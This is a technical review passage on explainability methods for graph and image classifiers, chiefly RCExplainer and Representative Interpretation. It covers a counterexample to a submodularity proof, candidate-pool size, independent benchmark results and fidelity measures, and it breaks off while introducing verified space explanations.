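Lam and colleagues proved that the number of images their chosen boundaries exclude is submodular, meaning that adding boundaries brings diminishing returns. Bajaj and colleagues give a similar proof for RCExplainer. They consider a set of boundaries P and a larger set Q that contains it, and say that every graph in Q's region must also be in P's. A new boundary would then remove at least as many graphs from P's region as from Q's.

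That would be true if adding boundaries only shrank the existing region. But RCExplainer always chooses the cell that covers the most graphs of the class, and a new boundary can split that cell so that a different one now covers the most. The chosen region then moves to another part of the space.

For example, seven graphs of class c might lie on a line at −4, −3, −1.5, −1, 1, 3 and 4, with two graphs of another class at 3.5 and 5. The pool has two boundaries, at −2 and 0. Neither separates the two other-class graphs from the class-c graphs at 1, 3 and 4, so the pool lacks a boundary it would need for a perfect result. The boundary at −2 has class-c graphs on both sides, which can easily happen when a hyperplane extends beyond the piece that separates two classes.

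| Boundaries in place | Class-c graphs in each cell, left to right | Chosen region | g(P) | h(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | the whole line | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 4, 3 | left of 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | 2, 5 | right of −2 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 and 0 | 2, 2, 3 | right of 0 | 3 | 2 |

With only the boundary at 0, the region is the left half of the line. It covers four class-c graphs and no others. Adding the boundary at −2 splits those four into two pairs. The cell to the right of 0 has three class-c graphs, now the most of any cell, so it becomes the region, which then covers both other-class graphs. The new region shares no graphs with the old one, which contradicts the proof. The example also contradicts the statement that h(P) can never rise when a boundary is added.

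The same error affects the tolerance δ. RCExplainer sets δ to the value of h for the whole pool, which is 2 here. The boundary at 0 satisfies the constraint with δ = 0, although Bajaj and colleagues call the pool's value the smallest for which the problem has a solution. The greedy method starts with no boundaries, so its region is the whole line, which contains two other-class graphs. This already meets the limit of 2, so the method stops without choosing any boundaries.

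With δ = 2, the empty set is the best solution because it covers all seven class-c graphs. The problem in this case is therefore the loose limit, not the greedy rule. Setting δ to zero by hand would make the method choose the boundary at 0. So would the stricter stopping rule that one sentence in the paper describes, under which the process reduces h until it is smaller than δ, not just equal to it. But that rule could never be met when δ is zero, so it can't be what the method requires in general.

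An empty set of boundaries also breaks the training. The same-side loss divides by the number of boundaries in the region, which is zero, and the crossing loss takes the minimum of an empty list. All seven graphs count as covered, so the peeling process ends without searching for another region, and the explanation network has no usable loss for any of them.

With just these two boundaries, g and h still satisfy the inequality for diminishing returns, even though the proof's reasoning fails. Adding a third boundary, at 2, violates the inequality. If only the boundary at 0 is in place, adding the one at 2 doesn't split the fullest cell, so the region loses no class-c graphs. If the boundaries at −2 and 0 are both in place, adding the one at 2 splits the fullest cell and lowers g from 3 to 2. The region loses more class-c graphs when the new boundary is added to the larger set, so the number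 of class-c graphs outside the region isn't submodular.

Jumps can also make the greedy rule rank boundaries wrongly. The rule divides by the fall in h, so a boundary that makes h rise has a negative score. Adding the second boundary to the one at 0 loses one class-c graph and adds two graphs from other classes, for a score of about −1/2. The rule as printed picks the smallest score, so it would select this harmful boundary over any helpful one if the process hadn't already stopped.

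The complete failure in the example requires the fullest cell of the whole pool to contain every other-class graph, which is unlikely with 50 boundaries and thousands of molecules. A milder failure is more plausible, in which the fullest cell could contain 20 other-class graphs while a slightly less full cell contains none. Then δ would be 20 when it could have been zero. The region would include more errors than necessary, and the output would not show that a stricter region existed.

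### Fixing the region to one graph

The proof works if the region always has to contain one particular class-c graph x. The region is then the cell that contains x, however many other graphs are in it. Adding a boundary can shrink this region but can't move it elsewhere, so every graph in the region for a set of boundaries is also in the region for any subset of them. The numbers of excluded graphs are therefore submodular, as they are for Representative Interpretation, whose region must contain the image being explained.

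In the example, let x be the graph at −1. With both boundaries in place, its cell runs from −2 to 0 and contains no other-class graphs, so δ is zero. The boundary at 0 removes both other-class graphs and three class-c graphs, for a score of 3/2. The boundary at −2 removes no other-class graphs, so it isn't eligible. The method chooses the boundary at 0 and stops with a region that covers four class-c graphs and no other-class graphs.

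A problem remains with the three graphs on the right, because no boundary in the pool can separate the graph at 1 from the two other-class graphs. If x is the graph at 1, the tolerance δ is again 2, and the method again chooses no boundaries. This time δ cannot be any lower, and the only remedy is a pool with better candidates.

The result now depends on the choice of x. To still cover as many graphs as possible, RCExplainer could try every uncovered graph as x and keep the region with the highest coverage. The Mutagenicity training set has about 3,470 graphs. With 50 candidate boundaries, one greedy run checks whether a boundary excludes a graph at most about 4.4 million times, so trying every graph once would take at most about 15 billion checks. An ordinary computer can do that many simple checks, and they would be needed only before training. Later rounds of peeling would add more checks,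 but with fewer graphs to try.

Bajaj and colleagues released their code, but their paper describes only the version that takes the fullest cell. If the code reuses the selection step from Representative Interpretation, with one graph as x, it avoids the jumps and only the written proof is wrong. If it follows the printed formulas, some regions may have too high a tolerance or no boundaries. Running the code on the nine graphs on the line would show which method it uses. It should return the boundary at 0 if it starts from a graph on the left, and nothing if it follows the paper. Either way, the AUC scores and measured drops in confidence remain valid, because they come from running the explanation network and don't rely on the proof.

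## How many candidate boundaries are enough

By default, Representative Interpretation (Lam et al.) samples 50 boundaries in total, drawing on reference images from all classes, while RCExplainer (Bajaj et al.) samples 50 per class, or 400 on data with eight classes. Each group ran one experiment to support its choice, and neither tested a value above 70.

### Agreement on images

Lam and colleagues repeated their agreement test with pools of 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 70 boundaries on all four image data sets. For each size, they measured how often the decision regions matched the network's predictions and how often they matched the true labels. Both rates were low for the smallest pools, rose as the pool grew and then levelled off. They plot the results but do not list the exact values.

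In their main text, however, they write that the number of boundaries has little influence on performance. That may be true for pools of 50 and 70, but the results in their appendix contradict it for small pools. They may have been thinking of the heat maps, but they report average drop and average increase only for pools of 50.

The way the test combines regions may account for some of the poor results. Suppose the pool has one boundary and all the cats lie on the same side of it as x, a dog. The boundary can't exclude any cats, so the method chooses no boundaries, and the region around x is all of feature space. Where regions overlap, the one that covers the most reference images decides the label. This region covers all of them, so every image gets the label "dog" unless a "cat" region covers just as many. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, one such region among the 20 could reduce agreement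 to about 50 percent. Part of the early improvement may therefore come from eliminating a few useless regions.

The results for a pool of 50 also suggest why agreement stops rising. The table gives the percentage of covered images on which the regions and the network disagree.

| Data set | Reference images | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Retinal scans | 1.02 | 1.56 |
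| Food | 0.16 | 1.46 |

The method chooses boundaries using only the reference images. For cats and dogs, the regions mislabel seven or eight of the 5,000 reference images, and for food about five of 3,000. A larger pool of candidates would have almost no errors left to correct on these images, although disagreement on unseen images is five to nine times as common. Adding reference images might help more than adding candidates.

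The retinal scans would be a better test of larger pools, because about 100 of their 10,000 reference images still have the wrong region label. They also have four classes, so six pairs of classes share the 50 candidates. If they were spread evenly, each pair would have only about eight candidates.

### Confidence drop on BA-Community

Bajaj and colleagues tested pools of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70 boundaries on BA-Community, a synthetic graph with 1,400 nodes in eight classes. They plotted the confidence drop at sparsity levels from about 77 to 97 percent. The drop grew as the pool increased from 10 to 50, and they report that it saturated at 50. They tested only one larger pool, so the claim rests on a single comparison.

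BA-Community is a node classification task, whereas the paper's main results for confidence drop are for classifying whole graphs into two classes. The training objectives for the two tasks also differ. The paper reports no pool-size test for Mutagenicity, NCI1 or BA-2motifs.

Confidence drop is also an indirect measure of a pool's quality, because the boundaries affect it only through the explanation network. For any given number of edges, there is a largest achievable drop. If the explanation network is already close to that limit, better boundaries can't improve the result much. The network's limited capacity, with only 64 hidden units, could also prevent better boundaries from improving the result.

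Bajaj and colleagues also justify choosing 50 by saying that the boundaries selected from a pool of that size can cover all the samples of a class. But RCExplainer adds regions until it has covered every training sample of the class, so any pool meets this condition. Even an empty pool does, because with no boundaries a single region contains everything.

### Why the gains level off

Both groups give much the same explanation for the plateau, that further samples add little once the pool contains enough boundaries to build good regions. A short calculation shows how the plateau arises and why it would arise even if the pool still lacked important boundaries.

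Let p be the share of inputs from which the OpenBox formula produces a particular boundary. One random sample misses the boundary with probability 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The table gives this probability for four values of p.

| Share of inputs, p | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 50 | Missed by 70 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
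| 20% | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 3% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 49% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 2,995 |

A pool of 50 almost certainly contains a boundary that 20 percent of inputs produce, and probably contains one that 5 percent produce. It will miss most boundaries that only 1 percent produce. Increasing the pool to 70 changes little in any row, so comparing the two sizes can't show whether rare boundaries matter.

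The same reasoning applies to errors. Take an input x and an image o from another class, and let pₒ be the share of inputs that produce a boundary separating the two. The average number of other-class images that no candidate can exclude is then

the sum of (1 − pₒ)^m over all other-class images o

The average value of τ(x), the default tolerance, falls with each extra sample, but by less each time, whatever the network. We should therefore expect any network to produce a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, so this shape alone doesn't show that 50 candidates are enough.

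For example, suppose there are 2,500 dogs and 2,500 cats, and x is a dog. Six common boundaries each exclude 400 cats, and each comes from 15 percent of inputs. Ten rare boundaries each exclude ten cats, and each comes from 1 percent of inputs. No two boundaries exclude the same cat, and none excludes a dog.

| Samples | Cats left in the region, on average | Agreement with the network at that average |
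|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,139 | 53.9% |
| 5 | 1,160 | 68.3% |
| 10 | 563 | 81.6% |
| 30 | 92 | 96.4% |
| 50 | 61 | 97.6% |
| 70 | 50 | 98.1% |
| 300 | 5 | 99.8% |

Agreement rises by 28 points between 5 and 30 samples, almost entirely because larger pools contain more of the common boundaries. It rises by less than half a point between 50 and 70 samples. But using 300 samples would remove more than nine-tenths of the cats that are left at 50.

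### Adding a fifth candidate

In the earlier example, none of the candidates A to D excluded o6, so δ was 1 and the region covered nine same-class images and o6. Adding a fifth candidate that excludes only o6 would reduce δ to 0 and keep all nine same-class images in the region.

Each other-class image is now excluded by at least one candidate, so δ falls to 0. In the first round, B, D and the new candidate all have a ratio of 1, and the tie rule picks B because it removes the most images. In the second round, the new candidate still has a ratio of 1, compared with 3/2 for A and 2 for C, so the method picks it and removes o6. It then picks A to remove o1 and o2. The region keeps its nine same-class images and loses its only error, so agreement rises from 90 to 100 percent.

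The result is less clearly an improvement if the fifth candidate also excludes s4 to s8. With δ at 0, the region must still use this candidate, which the method picks last. Agreement again reaches 100 percent, but the region covers only four same-class images instead of nine. Agreement plotted against pool size would rise by the same amount in both cases.

### What agreement leaves out

Lam and colleagues report coverage only for a pool of 50, and only for all the regions combined. A larger pool could make each explanation less representative without changing agreement, and the published results wouldn't show this.

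The explanations could also keep changing after agreement has settled. Suppose ten different boundaries each exclude the same group of cats, and 1 percent of inputs produce each one. A pool of 50 has a 0.5 percent chance of missing all ten, so it will almost certainly exclude these cats. But it will contain only about four of the ten on average, and another pool may contain a different four. The two pools could give equally accurate regions with different boundaries and heat maps.

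With 50 candidates, agreement on unseen images had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.20 points over Lam and colleagues' five runs, and average drop was about as stable. The scores therefore vary little, but the runs may still have chosen different boundaries or highlighted different parts of an image. Comparing the heat maps for one image across several candidate pools would show whether they did.

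Small improvements are also hard to detect when agreement is near 99 percent. In a sample of 1,000 unseen images, that means about ten disagreements, and this number would vary by chance by about three from sample to sample. Halving the disagreements would raise agreement by only half a percentage point, which is barely visible on a scale from 0 to 100. Plotting the number of disagreements would show the change much more clearly.

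### If the head is a single linear layer

With eight classes, as in BA-Community, a linear head has at most 28 distinct boundaries. Bajaj and colleagues don't state how many layers their model's head has, only that they use the same architecture as the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers. The layer sizes in the trained model would show whether the head is linear.

With a linear head, seven boundaries are enough to enclose a class, one against each of the other classes. Once the pool contains those seven, no further sample can improve the region. The table shows how many boundaries a pool would contain on average if random samples produced all 28 equally often.

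| Samples | Distinct boundaries, out of 28 | Boundaries of one given class, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 18.6 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 23.5 | 5.9 |
| 70 | 25.8 | 6.5 |

A pool gains almost four of the seven boundaries as the number of samples rises from 10 to 50, but only about half a boundary from 50 to 70. This resembles the pattern that Bajaj and colleagues report. The numbers would differ with real samples, which wouldn't produce every pair equally often. Still, a linear head could explain the saturation by itself. If so, we could infer little from the result about a network with thousands of boundaries.

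The image results come only from four VGG-19 networks with at most four classes each. Whether 50 candidates would be enough for a network with 100 or 1,000 classes remains untested.

### An error bound for language models

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, studies language models and relates the number of samples to a mathematical limit on the error. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the paper treats every possible output as a separate class. A prompt lies on the decision boundary if two outputs tie for most likely. The paper estimates that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has about 10^169,790 decision regions, too many to list.

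They therefore measure how close each prompt is to a boundary using its decision potential, which is the squared difference between the log probabilities of its two most likely outputs. It is zero exactly on the boundary. To estimate it, they sample K outputs from the model and use the two most likely outputs in the sample.

Their main bound says that the error in this estimate is at most

2R²·√(ln(4/q) / 2K)

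R is the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities in the sample, and q is a failure probability the user chooses. The error bound should hold with probability at least 1 − q − 2ε, where ε is (1 − P)^K and P is the probability of the most likely output in the sample. If R stays the same, halving the bound takes four times as many samples. For R = 10 and q = 5 percent, the bound is about 42 with 50 samples and 2.1 with 20,000.

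As stated, however, this bound can fail because it leaves out the chance of missing the second most likely output. Suppose a model gives one output with probability 0.5, a second with probability 0.001, and each of 499,000 others with probability one in a million. A sample of 1,000 outputs misses the second one 37 percent of the time. When it does, the estimated potential is about 172 instead of 39. For q = 5 percent, the formula allows an error of only about 16, and ε is practically zero.

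Another theorem by Liang and colleagues deals with this problem. It concerns samples that contain both the most likely output and one nearly as likely as the true runner-up. If the true gap in log probability is Δ and the substitute falls short of the runner-up by at most η, the error is at most η(2Δ + η). The chance of failure is at most

(1 − P₁)^K + (1 − P₂)^K

where P₁ is the probability of the most likely output and P₂ is the total probability of the acceptable runners-up. These terms have the same form as the chance of missing a boundary. They also allow for substitutes, just as several boundaries may exclude the same cats.

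Liang and colleagues varied K from 10 to 20,000. They couldn't compute the exact value, so they used the estimate at 20,000 as the reference. The estimates approached the reference quickly, and with 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 with 90 percent confidence. That is still a large error near a boundary. If two outputs were tied, an estimate of 64 would make one look about 3,000 times as likely as the other. Their case studies used only 2,000 or 2,500 samples.

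The reference can also miss the same candidates as the smaller samples. The experiments used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 0.9. If one token has a probability of 0.95, the model always chooses it, so a runner-up with a different token at that step will never appear, however large K is. Similarly, no number of samples will find a boundary that none of the reference images produces.

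A language model provides the probability of each output drawn. If the distinct outputs in a sample have a total probability of 0.97 and the second most likely has a probability of 0.05, no output missing from the sample can be more likely than that one, because only 0.03 remains. Boundary sampling doesn't provide the corresponding shares for the boundaries of an image or graph classifier, so they have to be estimated from the pool.

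### Testing a pool directly

The table that records which side of each boundary every reference image lies on already allows a rough estimate of how many more cats the next random candidate would exclude. The estimate is the number of cats that exactly one of the m candidates separates from x, divided by m. If 25 cats are each separated from x by only one candidate in a pool of 50, the next candidate should exclude about half a cat on average, and 20 more candidates should exclude at most about ten cats in total.

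Random candidates have no special order, so each is equally likely to have come last. If exactly one of 51 candidates excludes a particular cat, there is a 1 in 51 chance that this candidate came last and none of the first 50 excluded the cat.

Much larger pools are also practical. With 1,000 candidates and 5,000 reference images, the greedy method needs at most about 2.5 billion simple checks for each region. A useful experiment would compare pools of 50, 200 and 1,000 candidates with a pool that uses every reference image, and report the coverage of each region. It should keep the tolerance δ fixed, for example at 25 cats, because the default rule changes δ with the pool, which would mix the effect of the tolerance with the effect of the pool.

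Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the last few boundaries, though. A boundary that only 1 percent of inputs produce takes 299 random samples to find with 95 percent confidence. If the region around x still contains a cat, a single run of the patent application's binary search between the feature maps of x and the cat can find a boundary that separates them.

The default rule would require the region to exclude that cat no matter how many dogs it also excluded, so a targeted search works best with a fixed tolerance.

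## Independent tests of RCExplainer and of its fidelity measure

Other researchers who tested RCExplainer mostly counted how often its explanations change the predicted label. This is a stricter test than the confidence drop that Bajaj and colleagues reported, because confidence can drop a lot while the label stays unchanged. The share of graphs whose label changed ranges from almost none to about 60 percent.

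### GNNX-Bench

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven factual explainers and four counterfactual ones on 13 data sets. A factual explainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. The counterfactual tests on whole graphs used five data sets of molecules or proteins and one of social networks, IMDB-B.

These tests compared RCExplainer with two other methods, CF² and CLEAR. CF² optimises a separate edge mask for each graph. CLEAR generates altered graphs with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. The table shows the percentage of graphs whose label changed, then the average number of edges altered.

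| Data set | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 60 / 1.1 | 10 / 1.0 | 45 / 17.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 60 / 1.0 | 50 / 2.8 | out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28 / 1.0 | 19 / 8.6 | 4 / 218.6 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10 / 1.0 | 4 / 10.5 | out of memory |
| AIDS | 9 / 1.0 | 2 / 5.3 | 16 / 164.9 |
| Proteins | 4 / 1.0 | 0 / – | out of memory |

RCExplainer changed the most labels on five of the six data sets. CLEAR did better on AIDS, but only by making about ten times as many changes as an average AIDS graph has edges. Kosan and colleagues rank RCExplainer first overall but note that it often fails, finding no counterfactual for about 90 percent of the AIDS graphs.

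CF² has no size listed on Proteins, where it changed no labels, so the sizes probably describe only successful explanations. If so, nearly all of RCExplainer's successes came from deleting a single edge. The graphs whose labels it changed may have been the ones closest to a boundary, and deleting five or six edges might have changed the labels of many more.

The benchmark has no results for RCExplainer on node classification. Kosan and colleagues write that only CF² and CF-GNNExplainer can explain node classification, but one of their tables lists RCExplainer as able to do it, and Bajaj and colleagues had already published such results. The benchmark therefore provides no independent check of RCExplainer's high scores on planted motifs.

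### Stability in the benchmark

Kosan and colleagues ran RCExplainer in a factual mode for their stability tests. They set the weight that balances its two main losses to 1, which keeps the same-side loss and switches off the crossing loss, so their results apply to explanations that preserve a label.

They measured stability by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. This is stricter than the AUC that Bajaj and colleagues used. In the earlier example, one bond dropped out of the top eight and the AUC was still 0.97. The old and new top eight share seven of the nine bonds that appear in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.78.

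Every method became less stable when the researchers added random edges to the graphs, especially on the dense graphs of IMDB-B. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently the most stable.

In another test, each explainer was trained three times with different random seeds, and its ten-edge explanations of the same network were compared. On Proteins, RCExplainer's similarity was between 0.85 and 0.91, and no other method scored above 0.55. On Mutagenicity, it scored 0.71 to 0.75, slightly below CF² at 0.77. Its scores of 0.95 and above on AIDS are less impressive because those graphs average only about 16 edges, and two random choices of ten edges from 16 would share about six.

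Explanations changed much more from one type of graph network to another. On four of the six data sets, the similarity between RCExplainer's explanations for the default network and those for three alternatives was only 0.26 to 0.56. Kosan and colleagues treat this as instability, but correct explanations should differ if the networks rely on different evidence.

RCExplainer and PGExplainer were both among the most stable methods under noise. Kosan and colleagues believe that RCExplainer's decision regions make it more robust, but PGExplainer has no decision regions, so the cause could again be that each method trains a single explanation network.

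### Later runs

Four of the GNNX-Bench researchers had already tested RCExplainer against their own method, GCFExplainer, in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). GCFExplainer looks for a few graphs with the desired label that lie close to many graphs with the undesired one. RCExplainer was the best of the existing methods, but the ten graphs GCFExplainer chose covered 46.9 percent more inputs. An input counts as covered if at least one of the ten graphs is within a set edit distance of it.

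*COMRECGC* (Fournier and Medya, 2025) also reports coverage figures for RCExplainer of 15.2 percent on NCI1, 32.0 percent on Mutagenicity, 9.0 percent on AIDS and 8.7 percent on Proteins. These are probably the 2022 results reprinted, because GCFExplainer's average gain over RCExplainer in this table is 47.0 percent, almost exactly the earlier figure, and Fournier and Medya say they left RCExplainer out of another experiment because GCFExplainer had already beaten it. Either way, coverage is poorly suited to RCExplainer, which explains one graph at a time by deleting edges and is not trained to produce graphs that lie near many other inputs.

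Zheng, He and Li (2026) reran RCExplainer in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. Their own system, GCSGNN, trains a classifier together with a small set of edits to its embeddings that are meant to change the label. It then decodes the edited embeddings into graphs. They used three sets of molecules and two sets of images converted to graphs, with pixels as nodes. In the table, coverage is the percentage of graphs in the undesired class for which the method found a valid counterfactual. The number after it measures how much the graph changed, so lower is better.

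| Data set | RCExplainer | GNNExplainer | GCFExplainer | GCSGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.04 / 4.7 | 0 / – | 2.8 / 8.1 | 80.3 / 16.3 |
| BZR_MD | 59.1 / 9.8 | 67.1 / 19.1 | 10.6 / 5.9 | 93.7 / 15.1 |
| MUTAG | 26.6 / 8.7 | 87.6 / 18.0 | 34.5 / 8.8 | 99.8 / 14.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 6.8 / 56.3 | 63.4 / 110.4 | over 72 hours | 85.9 / 21.5 |
| MNIST | 3.9 / 83.6 | 98.5 / 98.1 | over 72 hours | 97.8 / 42.6 |

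RCExplainer did better than CF-GNNExplainer on all five data sets, which fits the order that Bajaj and colleagues found. GNNExplainer was a weak competitor in the original paper, but after Zheng and colleagues modified it to look for counterfactuals, it changed far more labels than RCExplainer on three data sets and somewhat more on a fourth, though with larger edits.

In this comparison, however, all the separate explainers explained a trained GCSGNN, whose training already prepares it for one particular kind of counterfactual. RCExplainer might do better on an ordinary classifier. It changed 60 percent of the MUTAG labels in GNNX-Bench and only 27 percent here, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

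### How much the deletion rule matters

Some of the variation between studies may not come from how explainers rank edges. *MPGE* (2026) applied one deletion rule to stored edge rankings from several methods. The rule deletes edges from the top of the ranking and checks the label, up to a limit of eight edges and 35 percent of the graph.

On BBBP, a set of molecules labeled by whether they can cross the blood-brain barrier, the success rate of CF² rose from 2.8 to 63.9 percent. The method introduced in *MPGE* reached 65.3 percent. The test had 72 cases (24 graphs and three trained classifiers), so CF² went from two successes to 46, and the *MPGE* method had 47.

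The experiment concerns CF², but RCExplainer's low success rates could also come from its cut-off of 0.5 for edge weights, even if it ranks edges well. Using the same deletion rule for RCExplainer and GNNExplainer would compare them more fairly. This might not raise RCExplainer's success rate on AIDS, where the rate in *MPGE* stayed at 6.9 percent when the limit was raised from eight edges to 32, with the 35 percent limit still in place. On COX2_MD, another set of molecules, the same change raised the rate from 9.7 to 23.6 percent.

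### The selection step remains untested

No independent study appears to have varied RCExplainer's candidate pool or tested the method without its decision boundaries. Every run described here used the complete method, usually with the original settings, so good results could be due to the explanation network and bad results to the cut-off.

The only evidence on the selection step still comes from Bajaj and colleagues, who compared RCExplainer with a variant that has no boundaries and ran a single experiment on pool size. Repeating both within GNNX-Bench would take fairly little work, since its code is public and already includes RCExplainer. Adding the control with randomly drawn boundaries would show whether the greedy choice does better than chance.

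### When deletion makes the input strange

Measuring either the confidence drop or the change of label requires deleting part of the graph and running the network again. *GInX-Eval* (2023) objects that a graph with edges removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may behave differently because the input is strange, even if the removed edges carried no important information. The paper cites Hooker and colleagues (2018) for the general problem and adds that the risk is greater for graphs because they are discrete. One can dim a pixel slightly but cannot partly remove a bond.

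For example, RCExplainer marked the two nitro groups in a mutagenic molecule. Cutting the bonds between their nitrogen atoms and the carbon ring leaves the groups in the input as loose fragments. The network's confidence may then fall because a nitro group matters only when it is attached to a ring, or because the network was trained on few molecules in three pieces. Kosan and colleagues note that real molecules seldom consist of separate components, and they found that the graphs produced by counterfactual explainers differ from the originals in this respect.

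The mostly black images that Lam and colleagues used for average drop have the same problem, and some experiments with graphs suggest that the effect can be large. *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) included a baseline that changes node features at random. In one test on AIDS graphs, this baseline changed the label of every graph while altering about half of the features. The altered graphs were at an average distance of 24.1 from the mean embedding of the data set, compared with 3.7 for the paper's own method, which also changed every label. A method can therefore have a perfect success rate without identifying any evidence. Random changes to edges changed 46 percent of labels and gave a distance of only 2.6. This suggests that deleting edges may be less disruptive than scrambling features, although distance from the mean is a crude measure of how unusual a graph is.

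The GNNExplainer result on MNIST also looks suspicious. The classifier labeled 98.5 percent of zeros as ones after GNNExplainer changed them, but in the example that Zheng and colleagues show, the changes are scattered pixels that resemble neither digit.

*HiSE* (2026) reports a related failure for networks with several kinds of nodes and edges. After the researchers added meaningless noise features to the data, three explainers that work by masking or removing features often selected more of the noise than a random choice would. The paper attributes this to the disruption that masking causes, but the test doesn't separate that disruption from other possible causes.

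How much this matters depends on the claim. "Removing these five bonds changes the network's prediction" is true however odd the resulting graph is. But people usually want an explanation to show that the network predicted the label because of these five bonds, and that claim needs more support.

Comparing methods at equal sparsity doesn't remove the problem either, because RCExplainer's training rewards any deletion that moves the embedding across a boundary. RCExplainer may therefore learn to pick edges whose removal is especially disruptive, whereas training a method only to find supporting evidence doesn't encourage this. The boundary came from ordinary training graphs, but the embedding may cross it at a point far from all of them.

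A random control would at least measure the size of the effect. In the earlier example, removing the five bonds in the explanation lowered confidence by 0.61. If removing five random bonds lowered it by 0.40 on average, most of the 0.61 drop could be due to removing any five bonds, not those five in particular.

### Gentler removal and retraining

One remedy is to delete only some of the explanation at a time. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a family of measures with two probabilities, α₁ and α₂:

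- To test removal, delete each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ and leave the rest of the graph alone.
- To test whether the explanation is enough by itself, keep all of it and keep each other edge with probability α₂.

Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the usual measures. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so it stays realistic, but every explanation scores zero. The useful values lie in between, and choosing them means balancing how realistic the altered graphs are against how informative the scores are.

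Suppose α₁ is 0.4 and an explanation has five bonds. If the label depends on all five, a random deletion changes the label 92 percent of the time, which is the chance of losing at least one bond. But if the evidence is redundant and the label changes only when two particular bonds are both deleted, the chance is 16 percent. The measure would then give a low score to a correct explanation. This could happen with mutagenic molecules that have two nitro groups.

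Another approach replaces deletion with noise. *NICE* (2026) compares the two on data sets with known correct explanations. On the R-Count data set, edge masking with the correct explanation shifted the network's internal representation by 0.31 and reduced the target prediction by 0.57, while noise shifted the representation by 0.07 and reduced the prediction by 0.02. On R-Max, masking reduced the prediction by 0.36 and noise reduced it by 0.14.

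These numbers support the objection, since masking disturbed the prediction heavily even when the explanation was right. They are less convincing as evidence that noise solves the problem. When a random explanation replaced the correct one, the reductions under noise were 0.04 on R-Count and 0.13 on R-Max, practically the same as before. Such mild noise keeps the input similar to what the network has seen, but in this comparison it barely distinguished a correct explanation from a random one. NICE has stronger support from a comparison with the known answers, where its explanations scored 6.4 percent higher than the best competitor's on F1, which combines precision and recall.

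A retraining test deletes the explanations from all the graphs and trains a new network on what is left, so graphs with missing edges are no longer outside the training data. Kosan and colleagues did this with factual explanations and found that the new network often classified about as well as the original. They conclude that explanations capture only some of the signals in the data. This finding is useful for understanding the data, but the new network may have learned to use evidence that the original didn't use, so the test can't show whether an explanation of the original was wrong.

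Kosan and colleagues also suggest adding a generative model to the training objective, to penalise counterfactual graphs that are unlikely to occur. GCSGNN's decoder is a partial step towards this. It turned wide zeros into ones by adding a central vertical stroke and fading the loop, which looks far more like a real change of digit than scattered pixels do. However, GCSGNN explains only its own classifier, so it can't explain a network that someone else has already trained.

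### Data-grounded fidelity

In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain a graph classifier with logical rules. They check those rules only on unaltered graphs, using a measure called data-grounded fidelity.

To build the rules, the method records the shape of each node's neighbourhood and whether certain numbers in the node's embedding exceed a threshold. A decision tree then finds combinations of these patterns that predict the network's output. In a toy example with five graphs, the resulting rule assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and to class 0 otherwise.

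Data-grounded fidelity is the percentage of graphs, weighted by class, for which the rules give the same label as the network. A graph counts as an error if no rule applies to it or if the rules for two classes both apply. For example, if the rules match the network on 80 of 100 molecules, contradict it on eight, conflict with each other on five and do not apply to seven, the score before weighting is 80 percent.

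The measure also requires the rules to be in the form that a user sees. Geng and colleagues developed it because earlier systems computed fidelity on abstract concepts and only then picked subgraphs to illustrate them. One such system, GraphTrail, has a reported fidelity of 66 percent on Mutagenicity, but none of its explanation subgraphs is chemically valid or matches anything in the data set. LogicXGNN scores over 20 percent better on average than the earlier methods on the new measure, and it runs 10 to 100 times faster.

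The measure doesn't require deleting anything from the inputs, so strange inputs can't cause a high score. But it doesn't fix the problem with confidence drop, because it applies to rules that predict labels and can't score a set of edges from RCExplainer. It also can't show that the network uses what the rule describes. If nearly every molecule with a nitro group in the data also had a certain ring, a rule about the ring could agree with the network almost perfectly even if the network responded only to the nitro group. Testing which one the network uses would require molecules that have only one of the two. If the data has none, they have to be constructed, and they may again be unlike the training data.

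A similar test could compare the label of each of RCExplainer's decision regions with the network's prediction on new, unaltered graphs. Lam and colleagues used this agreement measure for images. It would test the chosen boundaries directly, without the explanation network or any deletion, and would make the effect of pool size much easier to see. It would not satisfy Geng and colleagues, though, because the regions are in the embedding space and a chemist can't read them as structures in a molecule.

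## Explanations whose regions are proved correct

A sampled decision region is tested only at the reference images inside it, so the network may give other points in the region a different label. Methods from formal verification, a field that proves properties of software and hardware, return a region together with a proof that the network gives every point in it the same label.

### Space explanations

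*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) defines a space explanation of a class as a logical formula that is true only of inputs the network assigns to that class. The formula's region is the set of inputs that satisfy it. For a network that predicts heart attacks, one inequality in the formula might combine age and cholesterol. Earlier provable explanations limited each feature separately, so their regions were boxes, which fit a slanted decision boundary poorly.

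The method begins with one input, s, and its class, c. It writes down two sets of conditions:

- A: every feature has the value it has in s.
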